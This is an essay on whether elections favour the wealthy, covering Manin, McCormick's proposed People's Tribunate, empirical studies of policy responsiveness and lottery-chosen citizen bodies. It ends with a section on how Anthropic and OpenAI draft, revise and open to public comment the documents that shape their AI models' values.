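Modern democracies don't reserve office for the "best citizens", so McCormick must explain why equal votes would have a similar result. In *The Principles of Representative Government* (1997), Bernard Manin argues that elections have an aristocratic effect even when everyone can vote and stand, and he gives four reasons.

Voters can prefer a candidate for any reason, including a famous surname, and nobody can make them treat candidates fairly. They also need some difference between the candidates in order to choose, so a successful candidate must have a quality that voters value and most people lack. People who already stand out attract attention before a campaign begins, and it costs money to become known.

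Manin thinks that public funding and spending limits could reduce the advantage of money. The other three causes are inherent in choosing, and only a lottery would avoid them. He doesn't conclude that elections are undemocratic, because every citizen has an equal vote in choosing and dismissing rulers, and because voters decide for themselves which qualities matter, which need not include wealth. In 1874 British voters elected two miners, Thomas Burt and Alexander Macdonald, to the House of Commons, whose members were unpaid. Burt could serve because the Northumberland miners' union paid him a salary.

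Burt's case suggests that much of the selection happens before anyone votes. Nicholas Carnes has found that Americans with manual and service jobs make up about half of the workforce, but only about 2 per cent of members of Congress come from such jobs. Yet when Carnes and Noam Lupu showed people in Britain, the United States and Argentina descriptions of hypothetical candidates, respondents were about as willing to support a worker as someone from a more privileged occupation. If real voters behave the same way, the main obstacle is that few workers can afford to run and parties rarely recruit them. Paying candidates a wage might then help a good deal. But the experiment gave every candidate equal attention, which Manin says never happens in real elections.

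### Was Machiavelli on the people's side?

In *The Many and the Few*, Balot and Trochimchuk (2012) agree with McCormick that Machiavelli does not fit comfortably into the republican tradition as historians such as Quentin Skinner have described it. But they deny that he was a democrat. On their reading, he doubted that ordinary citizens could govern themselves and wanted the elite to intervene continuously in political life, even while the people took part.

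Balot and Trochimchuk point to what the people do in Machiavelli's stories. The Roman nobles frustrated land reform by getting one tribune to oppose another. The people condemned Manlius Capitolinus, a patrician who had spread false accusations against his rivals, but the senate had already appointed a dictator to restrain him, and tribunes brought the charge. Balot and Trochimchuk do not find the people debating the case and giving reasons. They also think Machiavelli valued popular participation mainly because Rome's citizen-soldiers fought better for an empire in which they felt they had a stake.

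McCormick instead explains Machiavelli's praise of empire as an attempt to persuade the Florentine upper class to share power at home by promising it glory. Machiavelli dedicated the *Discourses* to two young men from that class. McCormick also suggests that ordinary readers could learn from the stories how nobles manipulate people and so how to resist them. Balot and Trochimchuk accept that readers might learn this but deny that Machiavelli was trying to teach it.

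The same passages can support either reading, because a writer who wanted to empower the people and one who wanted to teach nobles how to manage them would both have reason to describe the nobles' tricks. Balot and Trochimchuk considerably weaken the claim that Machiavelli is an authority for modern democrats. They do much less to weaken the diagnosis that wealthy people dominate elected governments, which may be true whether or not Machiavelli would have objected.

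### Who gets their way in the United States

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page examined 1,779 questions asked in national surveys of Americans between 1981 and 2002. Each question concerned a specific policy change, and they checked whether the federal government made that change within four years. They estimated support for the change among people in the middle of the income distribution and among those at the ninetieth percentile, whose households had about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side.

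Each of these three things predicts policy when considered alone. But middle-income and affluent people often agree, so the middle could seem influential just because it wants what the affluent want. Gilens and Page therefore used one statistical model with all three to estimate how policy varies with one group's views when the other groups' positions stay the same. The figure for the middle fell from 0.64 to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the figure for the affluent fell only from 0.81 to 0.76.

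In the model, a policy change has about an 18 per cent chance of adoption if one in five affluent people support it, and about a 45 per cent chance if four in five do. The chance stays at around 30 per cent whether few or many middle-income people support the change.

The results for interest groups raise a problem for Pettit, who expects movements and watchdog organisations to do much of the contesting, because the positions of large membership groups correlated only weakly (0.12) with average opinion. But these groups came from lists of powerful Washington lobbies and included gun owners as well as trade unions, so they are a poor guide to the environmental and consumer movements Pettit has in mind. All three influences together explain only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

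Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When do the Rich Win?*, used the same data to ask what happens when the majorities of the two income groups disagree. This is rare. On 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, or almost 90 per cent, most middle-income people and most rich people were on the same side. The other 185 turned out like this:

| | Proposals | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most middle-income people for, most rich people against | 78 | 20 | 58 |
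| Most rich people for, most middle-income people against | 107 | 40 | 67 |

The rich got their way 98 times (53 per cent) and middle-income people 87 times (47 per cent). This difference is not statistically distinguishable from an even split.

However, a coin toss is the wrong comparison, because it is hard to change anything in American politics, and only 60 of these 185 proposals succeeded. The rich were more often the side that wanted change, so they would have lost more often even if the government had ignored both groups. If proposals from each group had succeeded at the same rate, the middle would have won about 98 disputes and the rich about 87, the reverse of what happened. In fact, 37 per cent of the proposals that the rich favoured succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of those that the middle favoured, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

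In more than three-quarters of the cases where middle-income people got their way, policy stayed the same. That may be because they resisted change, or because most proposals fail anyway. Either way, they avoided changes they disliked much more often than they got changes they wanted, which is roughly the position of citizens who can object but not propose.

Poor people got their way less often. When they were the only group with a majority in favour, 13 of 70 proposals (19 per cent) passed, compared with 38 per cent when only the rich had a majority in favour. The rich did not always push policy to the right. Most of them supported access to the abortion pill RU-486, most middle-income people opposed it, and the policy changed.

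In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns (2015) argues that policy ends up about where it would be if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. The two groups may support a policy to different degrees, but they tend to rank policies in a similar order. Gilens calls this kind of coincidence a "pale, counterfeit, simulacrum of democracy", because people would get what they want without having any influence.

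### Beyond the United States

Elkjær and Klitgaard (2021), in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, reviewed 25 studies of several democracies, with 1,163 estimates. Overall, policy follows the preferences of the rich more closely than those of poorer citizens. The size of the gap depends heavily on the method. It is much wider when researchers put several income groups into one model, as Gilens and Page did, than when they model each group separately.

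One possible reason is that surveys measure richer people's opinions more accurately, because richer people tend to know more about politics. When two groups have similar views, a model that includes both can overstate the influence of the group whose opinions were measured better, even if politicians listen to both equally. Researchers still disagree about how far this explains the results.

Campaign money does not easily explain the review's findings. The United States has high inequality and private campaign finance, yet studies of other rich democracies report even larger gaps. The gaps are also not significantly larger on economic policy, where the rich have most to gain. Elkjær and Klitgaard therefore suspect a cause that works in much the same way everywhere, perhaps that poorer people vote less or that surveys measure their views badly. Manin's account would also fit, since all these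 countries elect their lawmakers.

Some comparative work reaches the opposite conclusion. Elkjær and Torben Iversen used a different method and found that the middle class dominates. Elkjær also asks whether democracies compensate poorer groups when market incomes become more unequal, in *Unequal Democracies*, a 2024 issue of the newsletter Democracy and Autocracy.

### Influence and domination

In Pettit's example, a slave with a kindly master may get most of what he wants and still be unfree. By the same reasoning, middle-income Americans could get the policy they want on nine questions out of ten and still be dominated, if they get it only because richer people happen to agree with them. The high rate of agreement that Branham and colleagues found therefore cannot show that middle-income Americans are free. The 185 cases in which the two groups disagreed are more informative. In those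 cases the rich have an advantage, but far less power than a master has over a slave.

Gilens and Page's model comes closer to what Pettit means by control, since it estimates whether policy would differ if people's opinions did. If the 0.03 figure is right, middle-income citizens don't have the equal share of control that Pettit requires. But it doesn't follow that the affluent dominate them. A household at the ninetieth income percentile might be a nurse married to an engineer, who can't interfere at will in their neighbours' lives. Politicians may follow the opinions of affluent people because the affluent vote more often or because they resemble the politicians themselves.

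Very rich people are more plausible masters, but national surveys include too few of them to study. According to the University of Michigan's CPS Blog, Page argues that millionaires and billionaires want quite different policies from average people. He, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed 83 wealthy people in and around Chicago and found that 40 per cent wanted a minimum wage high enough to keep a full-time worker's family out of poverty, compared with 78 per cent of the public. This shows a difference in aims, but showing domination would also require evidence that the wealthy can get their way and that nobody else can stop them.

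The American data also provide little evidence about contestation. Gilens left out questions that depended on Supreme Court rulings, so the data can't show whether courts correct the bias of elected politicians. They also include only proposals that pollsters thought worth asking about. If wealthy people keep an idea out of public discussion, it won't appear among the 1,779 proposals.

### What happens to vigilance

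Even if courts are open to everyone, someone has to want to use them. Maher (2017) makes this the main objection to Pettit in *The Corrupt Republic*. Pettit describes the people's power to resist as democracy's "trump card", and if citizens fail to keep watch on government, he blames weakness of will. Maher thinks this failure depends at least as much on how wealth shapes citizens' lives.

Maher takes this idea from Machiavelli's *Florentine Histories*. In fifteenth-century Florence, people who needed money or advancement came to rely on rich patrons, above all Cosimo de' Medici, instead of public institutions. By the time Cosimo dominated the republic, too few citizens were willing to defend it. Machiavelli called this condition corruption, and Maher sees something like it in the United States, where foundations and professionally run advocacy groups have largely replaced the unions, local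 parties and fraternal societies through which people of modest means used to act together.

Suppose a town closes its public clinic and a rich family's foundation opens a better one. The residents have gained an option, and on Pettit's account an offer or a reward does not by itself dominate anyone. A few years later, campaigners object to a tax law that protects the family's fortune. The campaign fails because many residents see no problem with the law, since the foundation has done more for them than the council did. The family may be sincere in its giving. Maher, unlike McCormick, does not need to assume that the rich want to oppress anyone, only that they can't be expected to limit the growth of their own power.

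This is a serious problem for Pettit's idea of virtual control, because he counts people's silence as a sign of control if they could have objected. The residents could have objected, but gratitude and habit made that unlikely. Pettit accepts that an added option can become a source of domination once people rely on it, so the family's power to close the clinic would count as domination if the town could no longer do without it. This is only a partial answer, because it doesn't cover residents who could manage without the clinic but still see no reason to complain.

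Maher describes a believable process but doesn't measure how common it is, or whether people who benefit from private giving contest less. Some people may have stopped taking part simply because they think politics doesn't work for them, not because they have grown fond of the wealthy. *Political Inequality* (2023), a working paper from the World Inequality Database, attributes a growing gap in turnout between rich and poor to poor people's belief that voting brings them less and less. When they stay at home, politicians have less reason to serve them.

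Private wealth has also paid for contestation. In the 1920s and 1930s the Garland Fund, endowed by a banker's heir, gave the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People money for a legal campaign against school segregation, which eventually led to the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling. But Megan Ming Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that the fund used its money to steer the association towards education when the association's own priority was stopping lynching and mob violence. Although the association was still challenging the state, a donor had helped decide which wrong it would challenge first.

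## Offices reserved for citizens who are not wealthy

Plebeians lost elections to patricians even when the law allowed them to lead Rome, and they regularly reached the highest office only after a place in it was reserved for them. By Livy's account, two tribunes of the plebs, Gaius Licinius and Lucius Sextius, began using their vetoes in 376 BC to block the election of senior magistrates, and they won re-election every year until the patricians gave way. From 367 BC the law required one of the two consuls to be a plebeian. Most of the plebeians who won were rich, however, and their families soon merged with the patricians into a new nobility. McCormick also proposes a reserved office, but he would reserve it for people without great wealth, whatever their birth, and fill it by lottery so that voters could not pass over ordinary people for someone more prominent.

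### Roman tribunes and Florentine provosts

The tribunate began in 494 BC, when plebeians burdened by debt left the city and stayed on a hill outside it until the senate agreed to let them have officers of their own. No patrician could be a tribune. From 457 BC there were ten tribunes, each serving for a year, and anyone who laid hands on one became an outlaw whom plebeians could kill. A tribune could protect a citizen from a magistrate and veto acts of the consuls and the senate, but only in person. He could also call the plebeians together and propose laws to them, and from 287 BC the laws they passed bound patricians too. Pettit counts the tribunes as editors of the law, but they were also its authors because they could propose it.

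Matsusaka (2026) includes the tribunes among the popular institutions of the Republic, which he considers a democracy, contrary to an older view that it was an oligarchy. The tribunes' record gives some support to both views. They won plebeians the consulship, but many of them came from wealthy families and hoped to enter the senate. Since any tribune could veto another, the nobles could block the others by winning over one of the ten.

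Machiavelli adapted the office for his own city in *Discourse of Niccolo Machiavelli on Reforming the State of Florence*, a plan he wrote around 1520 for the Medici pope Leo X. The plan gives the highest offices to sixty-five citizens serving for life. Below them are a council of two hundred, also serving for life, and a Great Council of at least six hundred.

Under Machiavelli's plan, sixteen captains of the city's companies would watch over the two smaller bodies. Each month four of the captains would serve as provosts, and each week one of the four would live in the palace with the nine men then governing, who could not act in his absence. He would have no vote, but he could stop a decision and send it to a larger group of the sixty-five. Two provosts could send that group's decisions to the two hundred, and three captains together could take a matter from the two hundred to the Great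 Council. Machiavelli wanted someone to watch powerful citizens and keep them from doing wrong. But he also thought that nobody should be able to stop public business unless somebody else could then carry it forward, so the provosts could stop a decision only by sending it to a larger body.

The plan bars the sixty-five from serving as provosts, but not rich men outside that group. Machiavelli offers the office partly to compensate ordinary citizens for losing the chance to sit in the Signoria, the city's government, under his reform. The provosts would have needed the pope's permission to act during his lifetime. The Medici never adopted the plan.

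### The People's Tribunate

McCormick had already called for offices closed to the wealthy in *Contain the Wealthy and Patrol the Magistrates* (2006). In *Machiavellian Democracy* he proposes amending the US Constitution to create a People's Tribunate of fifty-one citizens chosen by lottery each year. The wealthiest tenth of households and career public officeholders would be excluded. Members would serve a single one-year term, and the next year's tribunes could indict them by a two-thirds vote. In *Republican Constitutionalism*, Camila Vergara (2022) puts the number of eligible Americans at about 220 million, which gives each of them roughly one chance in 4.3 million of serving in any year.

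The Tribunate could use each of its powers once a year:

| Power | Reactive or initiating | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Veto an act of Congress | Reactive | The tribunes |
| Veto an executive order | Reactive | The tribunes |
| Veto a Supreme Court decision | Reactive | The tribunes |
| Call a national referendum | Initiating | The voters, whose approval makes the proposal a federal statute |
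| Impeach one official in each branch of government | Initiates a trial, but reacts to conduct | The Senate |

Most of these powers are editorial. The tribunes can propose a law of their own only through the referendum, which they can use once a year, whereas Swiss citizens can launch as many initiatives as they can gather signatures for. McCormick is therefore closer to Pettit on this point than their disagreement suggests.

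Pettit and McCormick differ over who should review laws and on what grounds. Pettit's tribunals wait for a complaint and decide it on public reasons. McCormick's tribunes could veto a law without a complaint or public reasons, whether because it served the rich or simply because they disliked it.

This freedom is most worrying when the tribunes review the Supreme Court. In 1967 the Court struck down state laws against marriage between people of different races. A Gallup poll the next year found that only 20 per cent of Americans approved of marriages between white and non-white people. Some who disapproved would not have wanted a ban, but a Tribunate chosen by lottery might well have vetoed the decision. The couples who needed the decision were a small minority, and most were not rich.

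A body of fifty-one tribunes could also misrepresent the public by chance. If 55 per cent of eligible citizens support a law, the chance that a majority of the tribunes will oppose it is still almost one in four. An essay in the magazine Noema suggests a citizens' assembly of about a hundred people, which Congress or a number of states could call to review a controversial constitutional ruling. With a hundred members, the risk falls to about one in six. *Force and Will* (2026) proposes a lottery-chosen body that would serve for one Supreme Court term and only advise the justices on fundamental rights. An unrepresentative panel therefore could not take away anyone's rights, but the panel would also have no power to stop the Court from doing so.

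### One veto, several bad laws

In *Power to the People*, his review of McCormick's book, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule admires McCormick for making a definite proposal but sees a flaw in it. If the tribunes can veto only one statute a year, the elite can have Congress pass two or more bad ones and lose only one.

The veto might still do some good if the prospect of it discouraged people from pushing such laws in the first place. Suppose each bad law is worth 10 to its backers and costs them 2 to pass, in favours and bad publicity. Their total gain would be:

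| Bad laws passed | Gain without a Tribunate | Gain if the tribunes veto one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −2 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 |
| 5 | 40 | 30 |

The veto reduces the backers' total gain by 10, however many laws they pass. It deters anyone who wants only one law, but anyone who can pass two or more carries on and has as much reason as before to add another. The veto deters more backers if bad laws are hard to pass. If passing each law also reduced their total gain by 8, they would have to pass six to come out ahead.

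Laws are not equally bad, and the tribunes would presumably veto the worst. If five industries each want a favourable law and act separately, each has a reason to make its law less outrageous than the others, which might restrain them all. If they act together, they can add a sixth law that none of them needs but that is offensive enough to attract the veto. Congress could also combine everything into one bill, as it often does with spending. A single veto would then stop all the bad clauses, but it might also stop soldiers' pay, so the tribunes would hesitate to use it.

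Vermeule thinks McCormick could improve details like these. He could allow more vetoes, each of which would cost the backers another 10, but the tribunes could then block more good laws as well, and vetoes don't help citizens who want something to change. He could also go back to Machiavelli's design and let the tribunes only send a law to a larger body, which would reduce the need to limit how many laws they challenged.

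### Advisers and lay members

Vermeule's other main worry is that the fifty-one tribunes, who serve for a year, will need experts to explain legislation such as a banking bill. Rome's upper class sometimes won over the tribunes, and Vermeule thinks a modern elite could influence today's tribunes more subtly by winning over their experts. McCormick replies that the experts should be as non-partisan as possible. Vermeule answers that economists or lawyers from both parties may share the assumptions of their class, so choosing them even-handedly would not remove the bias.

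American grand juries suggest how serious the problem is. A federal grand jury consists of 16 to 23 citizens who decide whether prosecutors may bring a serious charge, and the prosecutors present their evidence without the defence there to respond. In 2010 federal prosecutors brought about 162,000 cases, and official statistics record only eleven in which a grand jury refused to indict. Many of the cases never needed a grand jury, and prosecutors presumably drop weak ones, but lay people who hear only one side still rarely reject it.

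Grand jurors can refuse to indict when a case makes them suspicious. In December 2025 two grand juries in Virginia, about a week apart, refused to indict Letitia James, the attorney general of New York, whom President Trump had publicly said he wanted prosecutors to charge. A Tribunate would do better to hear rival experts argue against each other than to rely on neutral ones. But as Vermeule points out, that would not help when all the available experts share the same blind spot.

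He also thinks that McCormick overlooks lay bodies that already exist inside American government agencies. His example is the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines. By law, three of its nine voting members must come from the general public, and at least two of those three must represent children whom a vaccine has injured or killed. People with that experience may notice things that doctors and lawyers miss. But the commission only advises the health secretary, who also appoints its members, whereas McCormick wants citizens to have a power that officials cannot ignore.

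### Equal citizens or two classes

Urbinati objects that reserving offices by class gives up equal citizenship. In her view, people in a democracy take part in making law as citizens, with the same right to do so whether they are rich or poor. A rule that bars a tenth of households from an office with power over legislation breaks with *isonomia*, her ideal of an equal share in power.

Her history of Rome adds to the objection. Plebeians had tribunes to protect them, but their votes counted for far less than those of the rich in electing consuls. Reserving an office for ordinary citizens can therefore console them for inequality without reducing it. Machiavelli's plan for Florence has the same drawback, since it gives ordinary citizens provosts but lets sixty-five prominent men govern for life.

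McCormick thinks this kind of equality hides the problem. In *Greater, more honorable and more useful to the republic* (2010), he argues that modern constitutions treat the sovereign people as "sociologically anonymous", with no distinction between rich and poor. In a passage of *Machiavellian Democracy* that Vergara quotes, he adds that counting the wealthy as part of "the people" allows them to dominate in "largely uncontested ways". A reserved office would at least make this division visible. The rich would keep their votes and could still hold every other office.

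Excluding the wealthiest tenth would make less difference than either side implies. A lottery open to everyone would give them only about five of the fifty-one seats and would almost never pick a billionaire. Most of the people the rule kept out would come from households worth more than about $1.9 million, the level at which the top tenth began in 2022. Many of these households are retired couples with a pension and a valuable house.

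Five well-off members might still have more influence than their five votes give them. Fred Strodtbeck and his colleagues, who studied mock juries in the 1950s, found that jurors from high-status occupations talked more and became foremen more often. But good chairing could reduce this advantage without barring anyone, so the advantage is a weak reason for departing from equal eligibility.

*Why don't philosophers propose institutional reforms?* shows how to keep the office of tribune without excluding the wealthy from it. It objects that McCormick's division between the people and the wealthy conflicts with liberal principles of individual freedom, and that his tribunes would not be properly accountable. Its "neo-tribunes" could not veto a law but could call a referendum on repealing it. If voters rejected repeal in three of these referendums, all the neo-tribunes would be replaced. This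 scheme is closer to Machiavelli's provosts than McCormick's is, because the neo-tribunes only refer the decision to a larger body.

A reviewer asks whom the tribunes would represent. In Rome and Florence, according to *12.02.17, McCormick, Machiavellian Democracy* (2012), the law identified the people in McCormick's sense by excluding them from certain assemblies and offices. Today the bottom nine-tenths by wealth include evangelical conservatives and committed secularists, who would bring their existing quarrels into the Tribunate. The body could still decide by majority vote, but its members may use their one veto on a religious dispute and let a tax break for the wealthy stand. McCormick would have to accept that result, because he wants ordinary citizens to judge for themselves.

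His later work is harder to reconcile with any kind of equal citizenship. In a 2018 paper that Vergara discusses, he proposes trials in which large citizen juries could impose the death penalty for political or economic corruption, but only on public officials and the wealthy. He argues that rich people can escape prison or exile by buying pardons or arranging an early return. Vergara rejects capital punishment and points out that exempting poorer citizens would encourage corrupt people to recruit them as accomplices, since they would risk less if caught. A more basic republican objection is that executing rich people for crimes that carry lesser penalties for others exposes them to everyone else's uncontrolled power, which barring them from one office does not do.

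### Local councils and plebeian resignation

Vergara also rejects excluding people by wealth, and she thinks a Tribunate alone would be too little. She takes much of her proposal from the Marquis de Condorcet, who drafted a constitution for revolutionary France in 1793. Condorcet wanted citizens to meet in local assemblies of 450 to 900 people. Anyone with fifty supporting signatures could ask his assembly to review a law or consider a new one. If enough assemblies agreed, the proposal would spread from district to region to nation, and a legislature that refused to follow the result could be replaced. France never put the plan into effect.

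Vergara would add a network of local councils to existing constitutions. The councils could initiate, veto and repeal laws, recall representatives, and start the process of writing a new constitution. Tribunes chosen by lot at each level of government would carry out the councils' decisions and investigate corruption. If another branch of government disagreed with the tribunes about a corruption case, all the tribunes would judge it together. Elected politicians would still govern from day to day, but the councils could overrule them.

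Vermeule's arithmetic does not apply to this plan, because the councils can repeal as many bad laws as they like. The plan also gives ordinary people far more power to propose than McCormick does. But the people who turn up may end up controlling a council that is open to everyone. Frank Bryan studied more than 1,400 Vermont town meetings between 1970 and 1998 and found that about a fifth of registered voters attended on average, with lower rates in larger towns. Unlike an open meeting, a lottery can select people who would never volunteer.

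Vergara would also reduce inequality directly, by writing into the constitution a basic income, a limit on private wealth and collective control over the means of production. She believes Pettit's theory stands in the way of such measures, because taking wealth from a minority would not follow that minority's interests and opinions and so would count as domination. This misreads Pettit, who objects to interference that people do not control on equal terms. People can control a tax on equal terms even if those who pay most of it voted against it. Her stronger complaint is that his institutions depend on citizens to point out problems but leave judges and experts to decide how to respond.

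Jeffrey Green expects much less from institutions. In *The Shadow of Unfairness* (2016), he argues that wealth will always buy some families a better education and more political influence than others. A liberal democracy can reduce this unfairness but never remove it, so ordinary citizens will always be second-class to some degree. Green thinks they should admit this. He would place special burdens on the very rich, even where taking their money would not make anyone else better off, because their advantages can never be entirely fair. He also defends the Epicurean idea that people may reasonably seek contentment outside politics.

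McCormick's own numbers give Green some support. In a year when fifty-one people sit in the Tribunate, the other 220 million eligible people are still spectators. But resignation can be self-fulfilling, because people who expect to be second-class will not bother to demand a vote on anything, and the rich will find it easier to get their way. Green's special burdens would also need a law, and he says less than Vergara about how ordinary people could get one passed.

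### Two drafts that voters rejected

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia let citizens chosen by lot design a new voting system. Its Citizens' Assembly had one man and one woman from each of the province's 79 electoral districts, two Indigenous members, and a chair appointed by the government. The members studied voting systems, held public hearings and debated for most of a year, and recommended a form of proportional representation by 146 votes to 7. The government had promised to put their proposal to a referendum unchanged. The Assembly therefore had agenda power over a question that parties elected under the old rules had little reason to raise.

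In May 2005, 57.7 per cent of voters supported the change, with majorities in 77 of the 79 districts. It would have passed under majority rule, but the government had set a threshold of 60 per cent, so the old system stayed. Vermeule says simply that voters rejected the Assembly's proposals. At a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39 per cent.

*When Citizens Decide* (2011), by Patrick Fournier and colleagues, compared this assembly with similar ones in Ontario and the Netherlands and found little sign that staff or interest groups had steered the members. This somewhat eases Vermeule's worry about experts, although few people's wealth depends on how a province counts its votes. Fred Cutler and colleagues found that many voters who knew little about the proposal supported it because people like themselves had written it. Choosing members by lottery gave those voters a reason for trust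 that a government committee could not have.

Chile also tried to have citizens write a constitution, on a much larger scale, but it elected the drafters. After mass protests in 2019, 78 per cent of voters chose to replace the constitution that dated from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. In 2021 they elected a convention of 155 members, with near-equal numbers of men and women, 17 seats for Indigenous peoples and many members from outside the established parties. The convention produced a draft of 388 articles that included broad social rights. In September 2022, 62 per cent of voters rejected it.

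Just over two in five eligible Chileans had voted in the election for the convention, but about 86 per cent voted in the 2022 referendum, when voting was compulsory. Rejection was on average even higher in poorer municipalities than in richer ones. Opponents of the draft raised far more money than its supporters, and false claims about it circulated widely, so the result did not purely reflect what Chileans thought of the text. But a body whose members resemble the population much more closely than parliament's do, and who intend to help the poor, can still write something that most poor people do not want.

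British Columbia and Chile cannot show whether excluding the wealthy helps, because neither excluded them. Both cases do give a reason to let voters accept or reject what an unusual body has drafted, as McCormick's referendum would. British Columbia also shows that whoever sets the threshold for approval can decide the outcome.

### Lottery-chosen citizens with binding power

Most of the recent citizens' assemblies can only advise, but a few have formal powers. Since 2019 the German-speaking community of Belgium, with fewer than 80,000 people, has had a permanent council of 24 citizens, chosen by lot from people who have served in earlier assemblies. The council picks the subjects that new citizens' assemblies will discuss. The community's parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and explain any refusal, but it makes the final decision. In Paris a permanent assembly of a hundred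 residents chosen by lot went further and wrote a measure on homelessness, which the elected city council adopted in July 2024.

Michigan provides stronger evidence, because its lottery-chosen citizens make the final decision. In 2018 its voters approved an initiative that moved the drawing of electoral districts from the state legislature to a commission of thirteen citizens, with four Democrats, four Republicans and five members who belong to neither party. Officials choose them at random from applicants, after party leaders in the legislature have struck out a few names. In his review of McCormick's book, Vermeule warned that if the elite really is so powerful, it will block any reform that threatens it. Michigan's voters got around their legislators by using the initiative. The US Constitution has no such procedure, so a state would be a more realistic place than Washington to try a Tribunate.

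The commission also excludes recent candidates, elected officials, party officers, lobbyists and close relatives of any of these, but it does not exclude people for being rich. A federal appeals court rejected Republicans' argument that this violated their constitutional rights. The exclusion is easier to defend than McCormick's because it concerns one task in which politicians have an obvious private interest. Rich people have a comparable interest in a law on inheritance tax but not in one on abortion, and McCormick's rule would exclude them from both decisions.

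In 2018, Democratic candidates for the Michigan House of Representatives won more votes than Republicans but only a minority of the seats. The commission's thirteen citizens, none of whom had political careers, then drew new maps, a technical job that politicians had an interest in doing badly. Under those maps, Democrats again won more votes in 2022 and took a narrow majority of the seats.

They had also made a serious mistake. In December 2023 federal judges ruled that the commission had drawn thirteen districts in and around Detroit mainly on the basis of race, which the US Constitution forbids. Its advisers had repeatedly told the members to reduce the share of Black voters in these districts, believing that the law required it, and the members had followed the advice. This was close to what Vermeule had feared, since nobody had bribed the members and the advice did not come from one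 party. Black residents of Detroit brought the case and won, and the commission had to redraw the maps. Even with ordinary citizens chosen by lottery in charge, the people they had wronged still needed a court in which to challenge them.

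## Who writes the values of AI systems and who can challenge them

Black residents of Detroit could defeat Michigan's redistricting commission in court because the commissioners had to follow the US Constitution and judges could order new maps. Someone who dislikes an AI system's values usually has to start with the company that made it, because those values come largely from documents the company writes. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, its family of AI models, and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec for the models behind ChatGPT. Each company has also asked roughly a thousand members of the public what its models should do.

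### How a written document shapes a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of human writing. At that stage it can answer the same question in many ways, so the developer trains it further to favour some answers over others, using a written specification to help decide which ones.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and counts it as a violation if the model first asks the user to justify the business ethically. Graders who apply this rule will score the plan higher, and training then makes similar answers more likely. Another company could reasonably have chosen the opposite rule.

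The graders may be people or other models. In *Introducing the Model Spec*, published with the first draft of the Spec in May 2024, OpenAI said it planned to give the Spec to researchers and trainers who work with human ratings of answers, and wanted to find out how far models could learn from it directly. Anthropic has relied more on models since 2023, when it began training Claude with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles. Anthropic now also has Claude write training material based on the constitution, including conversations in which the constitution might matter, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers.

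Anthropic writes its document mainly for Claude and explains its reasons at length, hoping the model will apply them to cases nobody foresaw. OpenAI writes its document mainly for people, so that employees, users and policymakers can debate what the models should do.

Changing the wording of either text does not guarantee a change in a model's behaviour. OpenAI explains that training can lag behind a revision, that it can never cover every situation, and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. When the company revised the Model Spec in October 2026, it admitted that its models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A critic who wanted different behaviour would therefore need OpenAI to change both the document and the model.

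### Who drafts, approves and revises the documents

Anthropic published its current constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. According to the acknowledgements, Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the text. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections and led the revision of the autumn 2025 draft. Several Claude models commented on drafts and often wrote the first version of a passage.

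Seventeen named outsiders also gave detailed comments, including the philosopher Will MacAskill, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain and the Catholic bishop Paul Tighe. The acknowledgements list authors and commenters but no board or committee that approved the final text.

Anthropic treats Claude's constitution as the final authority on what it wants Claude to be, so its more specific guidelines must be consistent with that document. But the company can rewrite the constitution and expects to change it in important ways. It already has some specialised models that the constitution does not fully fit.

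Anthropic plans to keep consulting experts in law, philosophy, theology and other fields. It would also like more formal ways to find out what Claude thinks of the constitution. It hopes that other people outside the company will form a community to criticise documents of this kind. Anyone may copy or adapt the text, because Anthropic has given up its copyright, but a critic who publishes a better version cannot make the company train Claude on it.

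Anyone who works at OpenAI can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change to it. Dozens of employees have contributed text, and a broad group from different departments approves the final version. OpenAI reports that this group can often reach consensus once it has written down the trade-offs precisely. Ideas for changes come from public complaints, problems that staff notice in testing, new safety policies and new products.

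The public has been able to comment on the Model Spec since OpenAI published the first draft and opened a feedback form for two weeks, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI posts Model Spec revealing how it wants AI to behave* reported. OpenAI has revised the document often since then, and its *Model Release Notes* list updates in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The October 2025 update extended the guidance on self-harm to users who show signs of delusion or mania, and the December update added principles for teenagers.

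On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises how OpenAI divides control. The company writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers who build products on the models give instructions within those boundaries, and users give theirs within the limits set by OpenAI and the developers.

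A user has some control over her own conversations. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules by authority, and she can override many of the lower ones just by asking, for instance for a blunter tone or a one-sided argument. She cannot override rules at the highest level, called root. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the Spec is still the only source of root-level instructions, but OpenAI has moved a rule about limiting the side effects of a model's actions from root level down to user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside.

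thezvi also objected that OpenAI had dropped "love humanity" while describing the cuts as style guidance, which made a change of values look like an edit for tone. This is the sort of criticism that publication makes possible, and OpenAI invited it. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company asked for opinions on the new values and the balance between them. What it does with the replies is up to the company.

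### A constitution from the American public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI to try letting people outside the company write the rules for its AI. Anthropic's own staff had written the original constitution, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the company acknowledged that developers had played an "outsized role" in choosing the values.

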